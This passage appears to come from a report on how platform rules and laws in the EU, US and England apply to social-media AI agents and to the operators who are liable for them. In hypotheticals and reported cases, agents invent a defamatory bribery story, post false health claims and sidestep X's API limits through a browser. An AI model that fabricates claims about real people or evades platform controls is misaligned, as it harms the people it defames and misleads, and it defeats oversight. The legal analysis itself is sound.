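X has the most detailed rules for agents. Its *Automation rules* (2026) ban automated likes and allow only one automated reply per interaction, which the other person must have invited. Operators can't run several accounts for substantially similar purposes, but they can run related accounts with different content, such as one for each city a space telescope passes over. The retailer with 100 branches could therefore automate an account for each branch's opening hours and stock, but could not have all 100 accounts reply to the same customer.

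The rules also hold users responsible regardless of intent: "You are ultimately responsible for the actions taken with your account", including the actions of connected applications. Under them, an operator can't avoid responsibility by saying they did not order an action.

In February 2026, X began enforcing part of its policy through software. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), programs using X's interface can now reply to a post only if its author has mentioned or quoted the account. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, described this as closing the front door. An agent can still use the website through a browser, as AI Village's agents do, but X forbids this and may suspend the account permanently, a risk that a hostile operator may accept. The limit therefore works best against low-effort spam and against honest operators, who were the most likely to follow the rules anyway.

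Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behavior prohibits accounts from working together to deceive people, whatever they post. Meta can therefore remove two hundred fake accounts posing as mothers to promote a baby food without having to judge the food itself. The rule would not cover a single account labelled as an AI agent that posts large amounts of nonsense, because it has no false identity and isn't part of a network.

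TikTok's best-known AI rules apply more to content than to accounts. A label on a video shows that AI made the pictures, but not whether a person or an agent chose to post it. MediaPost's *TikTok Takes Clearer Stance Against AI Misinformation* quotes the company's warning that "Even with labels, some edited or AI-generated content can still be harmful". The updated guidelines took effect on September 13, 2025. TikTok (2025) said at the time that automation identified and removed over 85% of the content taken down for breaking the guidelines. TikTok (2024) had also banned the trade in artificial engagement and promised to remove fake followers and likes when it learned of them.

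Reddit's new Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post fits the intent of a community's rule, according to The Next Web (2026). Reddit had tested it in over 700 communities by August. A model could recognise a disguised advertisement that contains no banned words. It would have been much less likely to catch the University of Zurich's comments, which broke a rule against undisclosed AI but looked like ordinary arguments from people with relevant experience.

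Reddit is also restricting public access to its programming interface and moving outside apps onto its own platform, which gives it more control over permitted bots. But researchers who look for campaigns often depend on the same kind of access, and less access will make it harder for them to check what a platform reports about itself.

### What the law requires

An operator who breaks a platform's rules can lose their account. The penalties for breaking the law can be much heavier, but most of the relevant laws cover only part of what an agent does.

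In the European Union, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026. The provider of an AI system meant to interact with people must ensure that they are informed they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A museum that buys a finished agent isn't the provider, but one that assembles its own probably is. The article also covers open-source systems.

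Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply. The proposal didn't postpone the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

Operators who use AI professionally to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest have a separate duty to disclose that AI wrote it. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption gives operators a reason to use per-action approval, but Article 50 sets no minimum standard for the review, so an operator whose reviewer spends five seconds on each post might claim it too. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

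The EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms, not operators. The largest platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, must assess and reduce risks, such as those to elections, and must consider fake accounts and automated manipulation when they do. They can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for selling "verified" checkmarks without meaningfully checking buyers' identities and partly for obstructing researchers' access to data.

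The same act protects people from bad detectors. A platform must give reasons when it suspends an account and, unless it is a small company, let the user complain. It can't leave the decision on that complaint entirely to software. If all 19,800 people in the earlier example complained, qualified staff would have to supervise every decision, which gives the platform a financial reason to avoid banning them.

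The United States has no general federal requirement to disclose that an account is automated. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity, but only when the purpose is to deceive them in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the law. The law defines a bot as an account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person", so an operator who approves every post could argue that the account doesn't qualify. The law also doesn't cover an agent that poses as a local historian to gain followers and sells nothing.

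The Federal Trade Commission's rule on reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, fits the case of the invented mothers much better. Businesses may not create testimonials from people who don't exist, whether a person or a model writes them. They also may not misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose by buying followers, likes or views that they know or should know are fake. Penalties can exceed $50,000 per violation, so if each of the two hundred mothers posted one comment, the company could face more than $10 million in penalties. The rule covers only commerce, so it would not apply to a political party that invented two hundred voters.

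### "I did not order it"

Suppose the museum's agent, whose only instruction is to gain followers, posts a false story that a local builder bribed an official to let him demolish the old tannery. The director is asleep when the agent posts it. The builder sues for defamation, which generally requires a false and damaging statement about an identifiable person that reaches somebody else.

The director is unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that the agent published the post, because an agent isn't a legal person and can't take the blame instead. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

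For the same reason, a court can't simply treat the agent as an employee. Employers are usually liable for wrongs their staff commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. With an agent, no employee has committed a wrong, so in the US the builder would generally have to show that the museum itself was at fault.

If the builder is a private person, US law requires them to prove at least negligence. The builder could point out that the museum gave the agent an open-ended goal, let it name real people without review, and ignored widely reported cases of agents inventing facts. That seems a strong case. The museum could answer that it had a monitor and a rule sending every post that named a person to a reviewer, and that both failed for reasons nobody could have expected.

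The official in the story would find it much harder to win a defamation suit, because public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that recklessness requires evidence that the defendant actually had serious doubts about the truth. A director who never read the post had no doubts about it, so this defense gets stronger the less an operator reads.

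In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Court accepted that deliberately avoiding the truth can support a finding of malice. If the person directing an agent knew it made things up and arranged not to see its posts, an official suing over a false post could argue that the director deliberately avoided the truth. But the director might only have wanted to save time, and the official would need messages or logs from before the post appeared to prove otherwise.

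English law is stricter. A claimant must show serious harm to their reputation but generally needn't prove that the publisher was at fault, so it would matter less that the director was asleep.

Negligence can also apply outside defamation. If the agent posted that water from the town well cures infections, and a reader drank it and fell ill, the reader would have to show that the museum owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the illness. The case would probably depend on whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. Official guidance such as IMDA's doesn't bind the museum, but the reader's lawyers could use it as evidence of what a careful operator does.

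California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The museum, for example, could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. That argument gets weaker with every publicised incident, and it is weakest for an operator who has seen the agent misbehave and leaves it running, as MJ Rathbun's operator did for six days.

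In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made such claims easier to prove. In some cases, the directive would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It could help people claim compensation if a defective agent injures them or destroys their data, but it doesn't cover damage to their reputation.

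How much the operator's state of mind matters varies a great deal between these rules:

| Rule | What a claimant or regulator must show about the operator's mind | Difficulty if an agent acted unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Nothing; intent or negligence affects the size of the fine | Low |
| FTC rule on fake followers | The buyer knew or should have known they were fake | Moderate |
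| US defamation, private person | At least negligence | Moderate |
| California bot law | Intent to mislead about the account's artificial identity, in order to deceive | High |
| US defamation, public figure | Knowledge that the statement was false, or serious doubts about it | High |

Intermediaries make knowledge even harder to prove, because a customer who ordered only "publicity" may avoid asking how the agency got it. Rules based on what someone should have known work better in these cases, because a regulator can point to the price, the speed and the sudden appearance of two hundred admirers without finding an incriminating message. Lawmakers who want to regulate agents should copy that standard, since operators can avoid knowledge much more easily than they can avoid warning signs.

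The injured person first has to find the operator. US law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so suing the platform would rarely work. A claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the platform to hand over account details, but US courts often want evidence that the claim has merit before they unmask an anonymous speaker. The details may then turn out to be a false name or point to a country that won't cooperate. A court order is a serious threat to the museum, and probably to the baby food company, but hardly to the operators of the Iranian meme network.
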